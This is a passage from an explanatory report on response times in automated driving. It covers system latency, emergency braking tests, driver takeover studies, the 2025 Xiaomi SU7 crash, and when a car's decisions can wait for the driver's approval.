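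Liu and colleagues also quote figures from commercial vehicles travelling at 5.6 m/s, or about 20 km/h. With the average latency of 164 ms, the vehicles could avoid an obstacle 5 m away, but with a latency of 740 ms, from the slow end of the range, they needed at least 8.3 m. The safe following distance described in the previous section must likewise use the slowest response time for ρ, because a car that allows only for its average response time will sometimes follow too closely.

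### Adding delay until the car crashes

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, May 2026) reports what happens when a driving system becomes steadily slower. The system was an end-to-end network, which turns camera pictures into steering, accelerator and brake commands without separate stages for tracking or planning. It drove a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using a single camera that took 20 pictures a second. Each version of the network made 12 runs at each delay, covering four routes in two towns with three levels of traffic on each route.

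The researchers added a delay by holding back each new command for the chosen time. The car kept turning or accelerating under the previous command until the new one took effect.

| Added delay | Runs completed, out of 12 | Runs with a collision, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 ms | 11 to 12 | 0 to 3 |
| 200 ms | 0 to 1 | 10 to 12 |

Collisions jumped and completion began to fall sharply at around 150 ms, which Weng and Yun call a cliff. One version of the network still completed 11 of its 12 runs at 150 ms, but it had a collision in 7 of them. The car also crossed lane markings about 66 times per route, compared with about 10 at 100 ms. This suggests that it was losing control of its steering as well as braking too late. A late steering correction can push the car past the middle of the lane, and the next correction then has to be larger.

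The 150 ms limit applies to this network and simulator. From 100 ms up, Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands along with the delay, so at 200 ms the network issued only five commands a second instead of 20. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones. It also had only twelve runs, and Weng and Yun list tests in real vehicles and with irregular delays as future work.

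Huang and colleagues' van could still drive with much longer delays. On a 143 m route with one right turn, at up to 4 m/s, LTF completed all its trips with an extra 0.5 or 1.0 seconds of delay, although the steering became jerky at 1.0 seconds. With an extra 2.0 seconds, the steering wheel swung further and further from side to side, and the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

Low speed is one reason for the difference. Another is that LTF plans a path covering the next 4 seconds. Every 10 ms, the van's controller compared the latest path with the van's current position and corrected the steering, so the van still got new commands from an old plan. In a separate simulation, Huang and colleagues kept the last command in effect whenever a plan was more than half a second late, and a network called SimLingo then had collisions on 80 to 90% of routes. But when the researchers froze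 SimLingo's camera image for up to 3 seconds at a time and kept its speed and position up to date, collisions stayed near their normal level.

The van could tolerate delay when it only had to stay on a quiet road. A plan based on an old camera image can still guide a car round a bend, because the bend does not move, but it cannot account for a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took the image.

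### Fast or certain

A system can respond sooner if it acts on less evidence, but it will make more mistakes. Sensors sometimes report objects that do not exist. To filter these out, fusion software typically starts tracking an object only after detecting it in a certain number of recent frames. Liu and colleagues point out that prediction and planning do not react to an object until then, even if it is real.

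Suppose a sensor takes ten frames a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one frame out of a hundred. A car that braked on a single frame would brake for nothing 360 times an hour. Waiting for two such frames in a row would reduce this to about 3.6 times an hour, and waiting for three would reduce it to about once every 28 hours. Each extra frame delays braking by 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 m. These false-alarm rates assume the errors in successive frames are independent. In practice, a reflection or a shadow can cause errors in many frames in a row, so waiting helps less.

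A false alarm can itself cause a crash, because the driver behind does not expect the car to brake hard on an empty road. At 100 km/h, the common two-second gap is 56 m, less than the 63 m minimum in the previous section for a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds.

Similarly, a network processes smaller pictures faster but misses small objects. In Weng and Yun's experiment, a network that used reduced pictures and responded in 50 ms drove through 42 red lights in 12 runs. With full-size pictures and a 100 ms response, the number fell to 14. A network that switched to full-size pictures only near traffic lights drove through 15 red lights and had no collisions. The simulator supplied the locations of the lights, which a real car would have to get from a map.

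Automatic emergency braking, which many production cars have, often waits to gain certainty. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) lists reasons why such a system may brake too late to prevent a crash. It may not have detected the other vehicle in time, or the driver may be accelerating. Some systems also delay braking while the driver could still avoid the crash by steering.

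This last rule limits the speeds at which emergency braking can prevent a crash. Above about 45 km/h, a driver can still steer round a stationary car after it is too late to avoid it by braking, so a system that waits for the driver to steer can only make the impact less severe.

Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Will it stop?*, based on tests in March 2026 in which they drove two production cars towards a stationary dummy car. They combined the results for both cars. Emergency braking came late and reached full force quickly, typically about a second after a warning sound. The warning counts as notice in the terms of the first section, but it leaves the driver little time to respond. The braking succeeded in every standard test below 40 km/h and was less reliable at higher speeds. In 20 tests at up to 70 km/h, it stopped the car 16 times, and the driver had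 to steer away in the other four. Twenty tests are too few to establish how much speed affects reliability.

The cars' adaptive cruise control, a comfort feature, often began braking gently much earlier and succeeded almost every time at speeds up to 80 km/h. But it isn't a substitute, because it brakes only when the driver has switched it on.

### How designers make sure of a response

Designers first set a deadline for each stage or for the whole chain. The operating software can then run the most urgent task first. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) tested this on a simulated version of Autoware with a deadline of 100 ms from lidar data to collision check. The standard software met the deadline, but the slowest response fell below 25 ms when the processor always ran the task with the earliest deadline. The test covered only part of the chain and used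 a benchmark with a known workload.

Liu and colleagues gave each object around the car its own deadline, derived from the minimum distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. When time is short, their software switches to simpler processing. It predicts the movement of obstacles within 20 m first and the rest later, and it plans less far ahead. They did not shorten perception, because a faster version might miss an object that matters. Together with other changes to the software, this reduced Apollo's worst-case response time from 203 to 124 ms. In 329 difficult simulated scenes, it prevented 93% of Apollo's crashes and 61% of Autoware's. Journeys were about 6% longer on average, because the simpler processing sometimes leads to a more cautious manoeuvre.

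Another solution is to take slow computations out of the chain altogether. The system that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWIFT* runs on two graphics processors. One runs a large network that needs about 0.94 seconds to work out how the traffic is likely to develop, and it starts afresh every second. The other runs a smaller network that combines the latest forecast with current pictures and chooses a path in 110 ms, without waiting for the large one. For this to work, each forecast must stay useful until the next one is ready:

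forecast span ≥ update interval + computing time

Wang and colleagues trained the large network to look 2 seconds ahead, slightly more than the required 1.94 seconds. The same arrangement would suit a program that produces explanations, because the vehicle could keep driving without waiting for them.

None of this guarantees that every response will be on time. Yano and Azumi explain that computing times vary with the scene, the hardware's state and what else is running. A time limit that covers every case would be too pessimistic to use, and the longest time measured in tests, even with a margin added, may still be too short. They conclude that designers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines and must prepare for them.

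One precaution is to start the program on a timer instead of waiting for sensor data. In an example from *Maxwait* (2026), emergency braking uses lidar and a second sensor. If the program waited for data from both, a broken cable could block it permanently. With a timer, it runs at set times and uses whatever data has arrived. It can decide from the lidar alone if the second sensor's data is missing, or start an emergency procedure if the lidar data is missing.

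A simpler backup system can also stop the car. Autoware keeps copies of some of its localisation, planning and control software on a separate computer. These copies can carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in this case an emergency stop, using the car's own movement to estimate its position. Yano and Azumi want the main system to detect, while it is still computing, that it is about to miss a deadline, so that the stop can begin earlier.

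Emergency braking can also be a separate function. The decision to brake requires little more than the distance to the object ahead and the closing speed, so it does not have to wait for a planner to compare routes. Lowe and Guvenç argue for a dedicated subsystem that could also steer round obstacles at motorway speeds, a much more demanding task. Existing emergency functions can be very basic. Liu and colleagues mention one that makes the car stop or swerve suddenly when an obstacle is, for example, less than 1 m away. Braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop within 1 m only if it is travelling at about 13 km/h or less.

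### When the computer itself fails

A computer can also break down. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, deals with such faults by means of a fault-tolerant time interval. This is the time between a fault and the dangerous event that would follow if nothing intervened. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) sets out the requirement, which amounts to:

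detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Detection time lasts until the system recognises the fault, and reaction time lasts from then until the car reaches a safe state. For example, if a steering fault accelerates a car sideways at 1 m/s² and the lane marking is 0.9 m away, the car crosses the marking after √(2 × 0.9/1), or about 1.3 seconds. Detection and reaction must both fit within that interval. If a monitor expects a command every 30 ms and reports a fault after three missing commands, detection takes 90 ms, which leaves the backup about 1.2 seconds to take over and straighten the car. If the fault accelerates the car at 3 m/s², the interval is less than 0.8 seconds.

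Each danger has its own interval within which the car's computers must respond. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) sets one for each safety goal of an automated car. A switching program decides whether the main system or the backup is in control, and it must choose correctly and complete the switch within the interval. Spreading a function over many small computers makes this harder, because every connection adds delay. A single central computer is faster, but if it fails, everything it runs fails too unless there is a second one.

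Unlike the available time, the fault-tolerant time interval starts when something inside the car goes wrong. But if the design depends on the driver to prevent the crash, the driver's response must fit within this interval too.

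## How long does a driver need to understand a situation and respond?

To respond to a hazard, a driver has to notice it, look at it, understand what is happening, choose what to do, and move a hand or foot. A driver who was already watching the road may have finished the first steps before the car gives any warning, while one who was reading a phone still has to go through every step.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies of takeover time. This is the time from the car's takeover request, or from the moment the hazard appears if there is no request, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

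Takeover time ends when the driver begins to act, so a designer can compare it with the available time. If takeover time is longer than the available time, the driver starts too late, however well they brake or steer afterwards.

### Drivers who are already watching

People who expect a signal and know how to respond can do so in under a second. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average.

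A traffic hazard gives the driver more to work out. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had people drive a simulator by hand at 120 km/h. A vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed crashed cars 5 seconds away. The drivers began to brake or steer after 1.23 seconds on average, close to the 1.5 seconds allowed for an alert driver in the stopping example. But this average covers only four people and excludes a fifth who moved before the crashed cars came into view.

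Drivers who only supervise respond more slowly than those who are driving. In August 2015, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath's *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* reported a simulator test of 60 people aged 20 to 76. One group drove by hand, and another watched the road while the car drove itself. The other two groups read newspaper articles or played Tetris on a tablet. Each drive lasted only about five minutes, but even the people who watched the road responded later than those who had been driving. About 2.5 seconds after the takeover request, 90% of those who had watched the road had their hands on the wheel.

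Five minutes is a short test of attention. Early results from a follow-up study suggested that drivers with nothing else to do could not stay alert during longer automated drives, especially if they were short of sleep. A level 2 driver who has supervised for an hour may therefore respond more slowly than these figures.

### Five or seven seconds' warning

The main part of the experiment by Gold and colleagues tested people who had stopped watching altogether. The 32 participants, all BMW employees, sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers told them the system was flawless and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. The same crashed cars as in the manual test then appeared, with a tone and a dashboard icon. Half of the participants had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had 7.

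| Average result | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Acceleration during the manoeuvre | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration when people drove by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with 7 seconds' warning took longer than those with 5 seconds to decide what to do and act, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. Even with 7 seconds, the distracted drivers braked and swerved about twice as hard, measured by combined acceleration, as people who had driven by hand and had only 5 seconds.

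At 120 km/h, a driver braking hard at 7 m/s² must start 2.4 seconds before the impact would occur. A 5-second warning therefore leaves 2.6 seconds to start braking, and the average driver who braked did so with about half a second to spare.

Most drivers could change lanes instead, because the researchers had kept the middle lane empty. But only a few in either group looked over their shoulder before moving into it. If another vehicle had been in the blind spot, a prompt takeover could have ended in a crash. Three drivers in the 5-second group also stopped without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

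### Hands on the wheel, but not yet aware

A car can detect hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal, but neither shows that the driver has understood the traffic, so Kuehn and colleagues timed several responses separately. The table gives the time by which 90% of the Tetris players had made each response, and how far a car travels in that time at 120 km/h.

| Response after the takeover request | Time for 90% of drivers | Distance travelled |
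|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s | 100–133 m |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 200–233 m |
| Automated driving switched off | 7–8 s | 233–267 m |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s | 400–500 m |

A driver who has not looked in a mirror cannot judge whether a lane change is safe, so for a question about changing lanes, the 12 to 15 seconds in the last row are a better guide than the 6 or 7 seconds needed to reach the controls. Only part of this time is due to distraction, which added as much as 5 seconds. People who had been driving by hand also took a while to check the mirror and speedometer. A glance in the mirror is also only a rough sign of situation awareness, since the driver can still misjudge the speed of the car behind.

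Automated driving impaired simple braking less. When a critical event immediately followed the request, the groups in automated cars braked no later than those who had been driving. Braking for an obstacle straight ahead requires much less knowledge of the surroundings than changing lanes.

A hazard can also get worse after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. The danger took a median of 2.1 seconds to ease, which they define as the car no longer closing on the vehicle ahead or the time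 to collision returning to its earlier level.

This doesn't mean that most of these drivers braked badly. While the car is closing in, the time to collision changes each second by:

−1 + s·b/c²

Here s is the gap, c is the closing speed, and b is how much harder the driver's car brakes than the vehicle ahead. If the gap is 40 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds. The driver avoids a collision if b is just over c²/(2s), or 1.25 m/s², but the time to collision stops falling immediately only if b is at least c²/s, or 2.5 m/s². If b is a steady 2 m/s², the driver avoids the collision, although the time to collision keeps falling for another 1.1 seconds.

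The drivers had either contributed recordings made with openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, or taken part in the researchers' own drives, so they may know their cars' limits better than most people do. Even so, the recordings are a reason to keep emergency braking ready after a driver takes over. Kuehn and colleagues recommend the same because some of their participants crashed or nearly crashed after taking over. This happened about as often as it did among people who had driven manually throughout.

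### Drivers take longer when they have longer

Most early research on takeovers was about emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, reviewed 25 such studies and found that average takeover times rose with the time allowed. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6, and 3.04 when they had 7.

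Eriksson and Stanton then tested non-emergency takeovers. In a simulator, 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) in normal motorway conditions, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, until the car prompted them to take control. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more.

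Zhang and colleagues explain differences in takeover times by distinguishing between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over. Someone who took 25 seconds might have taken over in 4 if there had been a crash ahead. The longest average takeover time in the researchers' collection, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

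Braking also depends on urgency. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to 822 of their takeovers, in which drivers' deceleration in m/s² is roughly:

3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × c/s

The speed v and closing speed c are in metres per second, and the gap s is in metres. At 100 km/h, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, the formula gives 1.8 m/s² when the gap is 80 m and 4.2 m/s² when it is 40 m. The formula describes average behaviour, and individual drivers differ.

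Designers therefore cannot assume from an emergency experiment that drivers generally need only 2 seconds. The researchers at Southampton warn that a 7-second lead time in a routine handover may stress drivers, who may then swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily. Such reactions may be acceptable to avoid a crash, but otherwise they endanger other people.

### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that separates the effects of several conditions. In the baseline case, a level 3 car sounds a takeover request because of an urgent hazard. The driver is looking at a screen they aren't holding and doesn't have to consider other traffic. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

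| Condition | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.15 s |
| Driver is holding the device | 2.71 s |
| Other traffic affects the decision | 2.58 s |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| Car is at level 2 | 1.62 s |
| Hazard is moderately urgent | 2.75 s |
| Hazard is not urgent | 3.43 s |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 s |
| Request also includes vibration | 1.80 s |

The effects multiply in this model. Holding a device makes takeover time 1.26 times as long and surrounding traffic makes it 1.20 times as long, so a driver holding a device in traffic needs about 3.25 seconds to take over.

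Holding a device delays a driver's takeover more than looking at a screen does. In experiments that compared the two directly, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task on a fixed screen added 0.29 seconds. Moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing and processing the warning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently. Keeping the eyes closed added 1.19 seconds in the few experiments that tested it, and a driver who is actually asleep could take far longer.

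Traffic gives the driver more to look at and rules out some manoeuvres. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. In one experiment it covers, by Körber and colleagues, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds to take over on an almost empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

The evidence on age is mixed. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between young and old drivers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, where drivers were reading and the situation was not urgent, young drivers took 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) states that older people generally take longer, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect in the six studies that compared age groups. Simple reactions slow with age, but older drivers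 may compensate by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Hardly any of this research includes people over 80, so it cannot show that very old drivers respond in time.

Practice has a large effect on response time. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant went through several conditions, so many of the published averages include practised responses. A driver on a real motorway might receive a takeover request after months without one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training drivers to take over could achieve more than designing new kinds of warning.

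### Why an average is not enough

Designers have to allow for slow drivers as well as slow computers. A few very slow responses pull the average above the typical response time, so the typical driver can look safe while the slowest drivers far exceed the time limit.

In Körber and colleagues' experiment, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took an average of 3.66 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.24 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for response times and has a long tail of slow ones, the share of drivers who would act too late is as follows.

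| Time allowed before the driver must act | Drivers who act too late |
|---|---|
| 3.66 s (the average) | 43% |
| 5 s | 13% |
| 7 s | 1.7% |
| 10 s | 0.07% |

Across many cars, even 1.7% means many late responses, though not every one would lead to a crash, since the car may be able to brake by itself.

The last row is also very uncertain, because drivers in this experiment would have reached the obstacle after 7 seconds, so the researchers could not have recorded a longer time. Other studies have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so averages exclude them. They warn against using their own results to decide how much time is safe, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver.

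Kuehn and colleagues recommend allowing more than 8 seconds so that at least 90% of drivers can respond. Their simulated car stopped by itself if the driver had not taken over after 10 seconds, and some drivers needed it to. A time limit that 90% of drivers can meet is acceptable only if the car can keep the other 10% safe.

The driver also needs time to carry out the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues express this as:

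time allowed = takeover time + buffer

They compared the warning times researchers had recommended with the takeover times in the same experiments. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. But in six of the eleven experiments they list, researchers had tested several warning times and recommended the longest. Those experiments can show that 4 seconds was too short, but not that 7 or 8 seconds was enough.

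Liang and colleagues would prefer a car to predict how long its current driver will need and set the warning time accordingly. Sensors in the wheel and pedals could supply some of the information, and cameras could follow the driver's eyes. If a warning comes unnecessarily early, a driver who sees no danger may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The prediction would still have to allow for unusually slow responses, and a car can give an early warning only if its sensors detect the problem early.

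### Sound, light and vibration

A warning can shorten the first step, noticing the situation. A dashboard light works only if the driver looks at it, and someone absorbed in a film may not. Sound reaches the driver wherever they are looking. A driver touching a vibrating seat or steering wheel can feel the warning even while watching and listening to something else.

Sound and vibration each produced responses 1.41 seconds faster than a visual warning alone in the few experiments that compared them directly. Other experiments have found much smaller differences. Liang and colleagues list results from Yoon and colleagues, whose participants were watching a video when they received an urgent warning.

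| Warning | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Light | 2.42 s |
| Sound | 2.23 s |
| Vibration | 2.18 s |
| Light and vibration | 1.88 s |
| All three | 1.95 s |

Response times within each group varied by about a second, so the small differences between the combinations mean little. The safest conclusion is that an urgent warning should never rely on light alone.

The fastest signals convey the least information. A short tone or a buzz can tell the driver to look up, and a buzz on the left side of the seat can indicate a direction, but neither can explain that a lane is closed. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, signals that pointed towards the hazard did not shorten takeover time, though they could still help the driver choose a better manoeuvre. Text and pictures can convey more and stay visible, but reading them takes the driver's eyes off the road.

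Speech leaves the eyes free but takes time to hear. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a seven-word sentence takes 2.8 seconds, and a car at 120 km/h travels 93 m in that time. A car can start with a tone and a vibration, then give details if there is time. Kuehn and colleagues suggest a similar series of warnings, along with brief information about the traffic.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. Three university students died, according to Caixin Global's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025). The car had been driving with a level 2 system, and roadworks had forced traffic into an altered lane.

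Xiaomi gave the car's data to the police and published a timeline, which Gizmochina (2025) reproduced.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The assistance system is switched on, at a speed of 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | The system detects obstacles, issues a warning and begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the steering wheel 22° to the left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
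| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1° to the right and the pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

Fortune (2025), citing Xiaomi's account, reported that the system had also issued earlier alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel. The published data do not show whether the driver was watching the road.

By this timeline, the car crashed roughly 2 to 4 seconds after the warning. At 116 km/h, a driver braking at 7 m/s² has to start when the car is still 2.3 seconds from the barrier to stop in time. A 2-second warning would therefore have been too late even with instant hard braking, while a 4-second warning would have left the driver about 1.7 seconds to start braking. The driver took over after about one second, much faster than the average of 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' collection, but the car slowed by only 19 km/h before it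 hit the barrier.

In an experiment described on the website of iMotions, a company that makes software for human-behaviour research, drivers who were watching a video had to take over and get past a road hazard. Few managed it safely with 2 seconds' notice, while most did with 5 or 8. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports road tests in which two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane.

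Xiaomi said the SU7's automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *小米SU7事故后* (2025). The car therefore depended on the assistance system and the driver to respond to them. Industry experts told the newspaper that the driver is responsible at level 2, but that the rules did not make clear who is at fault when a driver fails to respond in time to a takeover request.

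Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reported shortly after the crash that authorities in the city of Tongling had set up a special investigation team. The team does not appear to have published any findings since. Caixin Global's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door Handle Safety* (February 2026) still referred only to reports that the doors had failed to open. The public account of those last seconds therefore rests on the manufacturer's data.

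## Which decisions can wait for the driver's approval?

A car can ask for approval only if the whole exchange with the driver ends before the last moment at which the manoeuvre still works. The computer's delays and the driver's add up, and the car also needs a margin because any step can take longer than expected:

detection + preparation + delivery + answer + execution + margin ≤ available time

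Timing starts when the hazard comes within range of the sensors, and detection lasts until the software recognises it. During preparation, the computer chooses a manoeuvre and prepares the explanation. Delivery lasts until the driver has read or heard the explanation. The answer covers the time the driver takes to understand the traffic, decide and press a button. Execution covers a last safety check and the delay before the brakes or steering respond. The manoeuvre itself does not appear on the left, because the available time ends when the manoeuvre must begin.

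*Explain It for Safety*, by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, proposes a method for working out whether an explanation could make a dangerous situation safer. In one example, a car that plans to swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle explains the problem to an oncoming vehicle so that the other vehicle can move over. The method first assumes that explaining takes no time. If even an instant explanation would not help, the designers must look for another safety measure. If it would help, they must replace the assumption with a realistic requirement, and if they can't, the method treats explaining as infeasible. The inequality is one such requirement.

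The table gives three sets of values for it.

| Step | Fastest exchange | Ordinary exchange | Slow exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Preparation | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Delivery | 0.5 s | 2.8 s | 4.0 s |
| Answer | 1.5 s | 3.0 s | 15.0 s |
| Execution | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Margin | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Total | 3.0 s | 7.7 s | 22.8 s |

In the fastest exchange, the car uses a tone and an icon, and the driver is alert with a thumb near the button. In the ordinary exchange, the car speaks a seven-word sentence, and the driver, who is watching the road, glances in the mirror before answering. In the slow exchange, the car uses the 4-second message from Muslim and colleagues, and the driver is like the slower Tetris players in Kuehn and colleagues' experiment, who took up to 15 seconds to first look in a mirror. The preparation times and margins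 are assumptions.

### The stationary obstacle and the slow lorry

In the earlier example of a stationary obstacle, a car at 100 km/h has 120 m in which to stop, so it must start braking within 2.3 seconds. Even the fastest exchange with the driver takes 3.0 seconds. Without any margin, that exchange takes 2.5 seconds, and the car still hits the obstacle at 29 km/h. In the ordinary exchange, the car finishes its sentence after 3.4 seconds, when it is less than a second from the obstacle and the driver has not begun to answer.

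A driver who pressed the button by reflex could approve a decision barely in time, but would not have judged it. People who only had to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, and at that speed the exchange would take about 1.9 seconds.

The lorry in the other example is 250 m ahead and travelling at 80 km/h. If nobody answers, the car must start slowing gently after about 34 seconds to keep a two-second gap. A gentle lane change takes about 4 seconds, so the car would have to start it within about 33 seconds. Even the slow exchange leaves about 10 seconds to spare.

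Between these two examples, whether a decision can wait for the driver's approval depends on the distance, the speeds and the driver. In the next table, the available time for each lorry ends when the car must begin to slow at 1 m/s².

| Situation with the car at 100 km/h | Available time | Exchanges that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle 120 m ahead | 2.3 s | None |
| Stationary obstacle 250 m ahead | 7.0 s | Fastest |
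| Lorry at 80 km/h, 120 m ahead | 11 s | Fastest and ordinary |
| Lorry at 60 km/h, 250 m ahead | 14 s | Fastest and ordinary |
| Lorry at 80 km/h, 250 m ahead | 34 s | All three |

In the second row, the ordinary exchange is only 0.7 seconds too long. That is less than its margin, so a designer who accepted a smaller margin could allow it. The time available also depends on speed. With the same 120 m view of a stationary obstacle, a car at 80 km/h has 3.8 seconds, enough for the fastest exchange, and a car at 50 km/h has 7.6 seconds, almost enough for the ordinary one.

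Designers can also turn the inequality round and ask how far the sensors must reach:

distance = v × (length of the exchange + v/(2a))

At 100 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s², a car would have to detect a stationary obstacle 138 m away to leave time for the fastest exchange, 269 m away for the ordinary one and 688 m away for the slow one. UN Regulation 157 requires a detection range of only 90 m at this speed.

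### Why emergency braking cannot depend on consent

A car must not ask the driver before it brakes in an emergency, because there is too little time and because answering takes the driver about as long as braking. To approve, a driver has to notice the hazard, understand it and decide, and then press a button instead of the brake pedal. A driver who can do that in time could have braked without being asked. Drivers who cannot answer, because they are asleep or looking at a phone, most need the car to brake for them.

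The car can check for a false alarm faster by waiting for one more sensor frame than by asking the driver to approve braking, and a driver who considers the braking a mistake can still override it. The best argument for asking first is that a driver can recognise a false alarm by seeing that the road is empty.

Braking needlessly is also usually less harmful than braking too late. A second of needless hard braking slows the car by 25 km/h, which can cause a crash if someone is following closely but usually only startles people. If the car in the main example starts braking a second too late, it hits the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

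The car can wait for the driver's approval before overtaking a slow lorry, because it can safely stay behind the lorry until the driver answers. A change of route is even less urgent. If the car proposes to leave the motorway at an exit 2 km ahead to avoid a traffic jam, it will reach the exit in 72 seconds at 100 km/h, and if the driver doesn't answer, the journey takes longer. A decision can therefore wait if there is enough time for the car to ask and the driver to answer, or if the car can do something safe in the meantime. Overtaking the lorry meets both conditions, but the stationary obstacle at 120 m meets neither unless the car starts braking.

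### What the car does if nobody answers

When a decision requires approval, the car acts only if the driver agrees, whereas with a veto it goes ahead unless the driver objects. The next table shows how each works for a lane change.

| What the driver does | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | The car stays behind the lorry | The car changes lanes, though the driver may not have looked |
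| Answers too late | A late yes could start the lane change after the gap has closed | A late no comes when the car is already crossing the lane marking |
| Wrongly agrees | The car moves towards a vehicle that the driver overlooked, unless its sensors detect it | The same |
| Wrongly refuses | The car stays behind the lorry for no reason | The same |

If the driver answers in time, the result is the same under either arrangement, even if the answer is wrong. The choice of default matters only when the driver is silent or late, and for silence a designer can compare the two with a little arithmetic. Suppose that the proposed manoeuvre is right with probability p. M is the harm if the car fails to carry out a right manoeuvre, and F is the harm if it carries out a wrong one. When the driver is silent, the expected harm is p × M under approval and (1 − p) × F under veto. Approval is therefore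 the safer default if:

p × M < (1 − p) × F

Suppose staying behind a lorry does 1 unit of harm and moving into an occupied lane does 1,000. If the system is right 99 times out of 100 and the driver doesn't respond, the expected harm is about 1 if the car needs approval to change lanes and 10 if it changes lanes unless the driver vetoes it. Veto becomes the safer default only if the system is right more than 999 times out of 1,000.

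Suppose that failing to brake in a real emergency causes 1,000 units of harm and braking for a false alarm causes 10. If nine alarms in ten are real and the driver doesn't respond, the expected harm is 900 when the car needs approval to brake and 1 when it brakes unless the driver vetoes it. Requiring approval would be safer only if fewer than about one alarm in a hundred were real. These harm values are invented, but the two results are so far apart that quite different values would lead to the same choice.

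A veto is still not the best arrangement for emergency braking, because the driver might wrongly object. If the car brakes and only informs the driver, a mistaken objection cannot keep the braking from starting. A veto is worth having only if correct objections prevent more harm than mistaken ones cause, and in an emergency the driver has little time to judge correctly.

The formula also favours veto more as systems improve, because p rises. But drivers tend to supervise a reliable system less closely, so their silence will more often be due to inattention, and a designer cannot treat it as agreement. The formula also assumes that people answer equally well under both arrangements, which only experiments with drivers can establish.

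A safe default also makes the time limit less strict. If the car will stay behind the lorry when the driver doesn't answer, missing the deadline doesn't matter much, so the designer can use a typical answer time in the inequality. If the car would crash without an answer, the designer has to allow enough time for almost every driver to respond.

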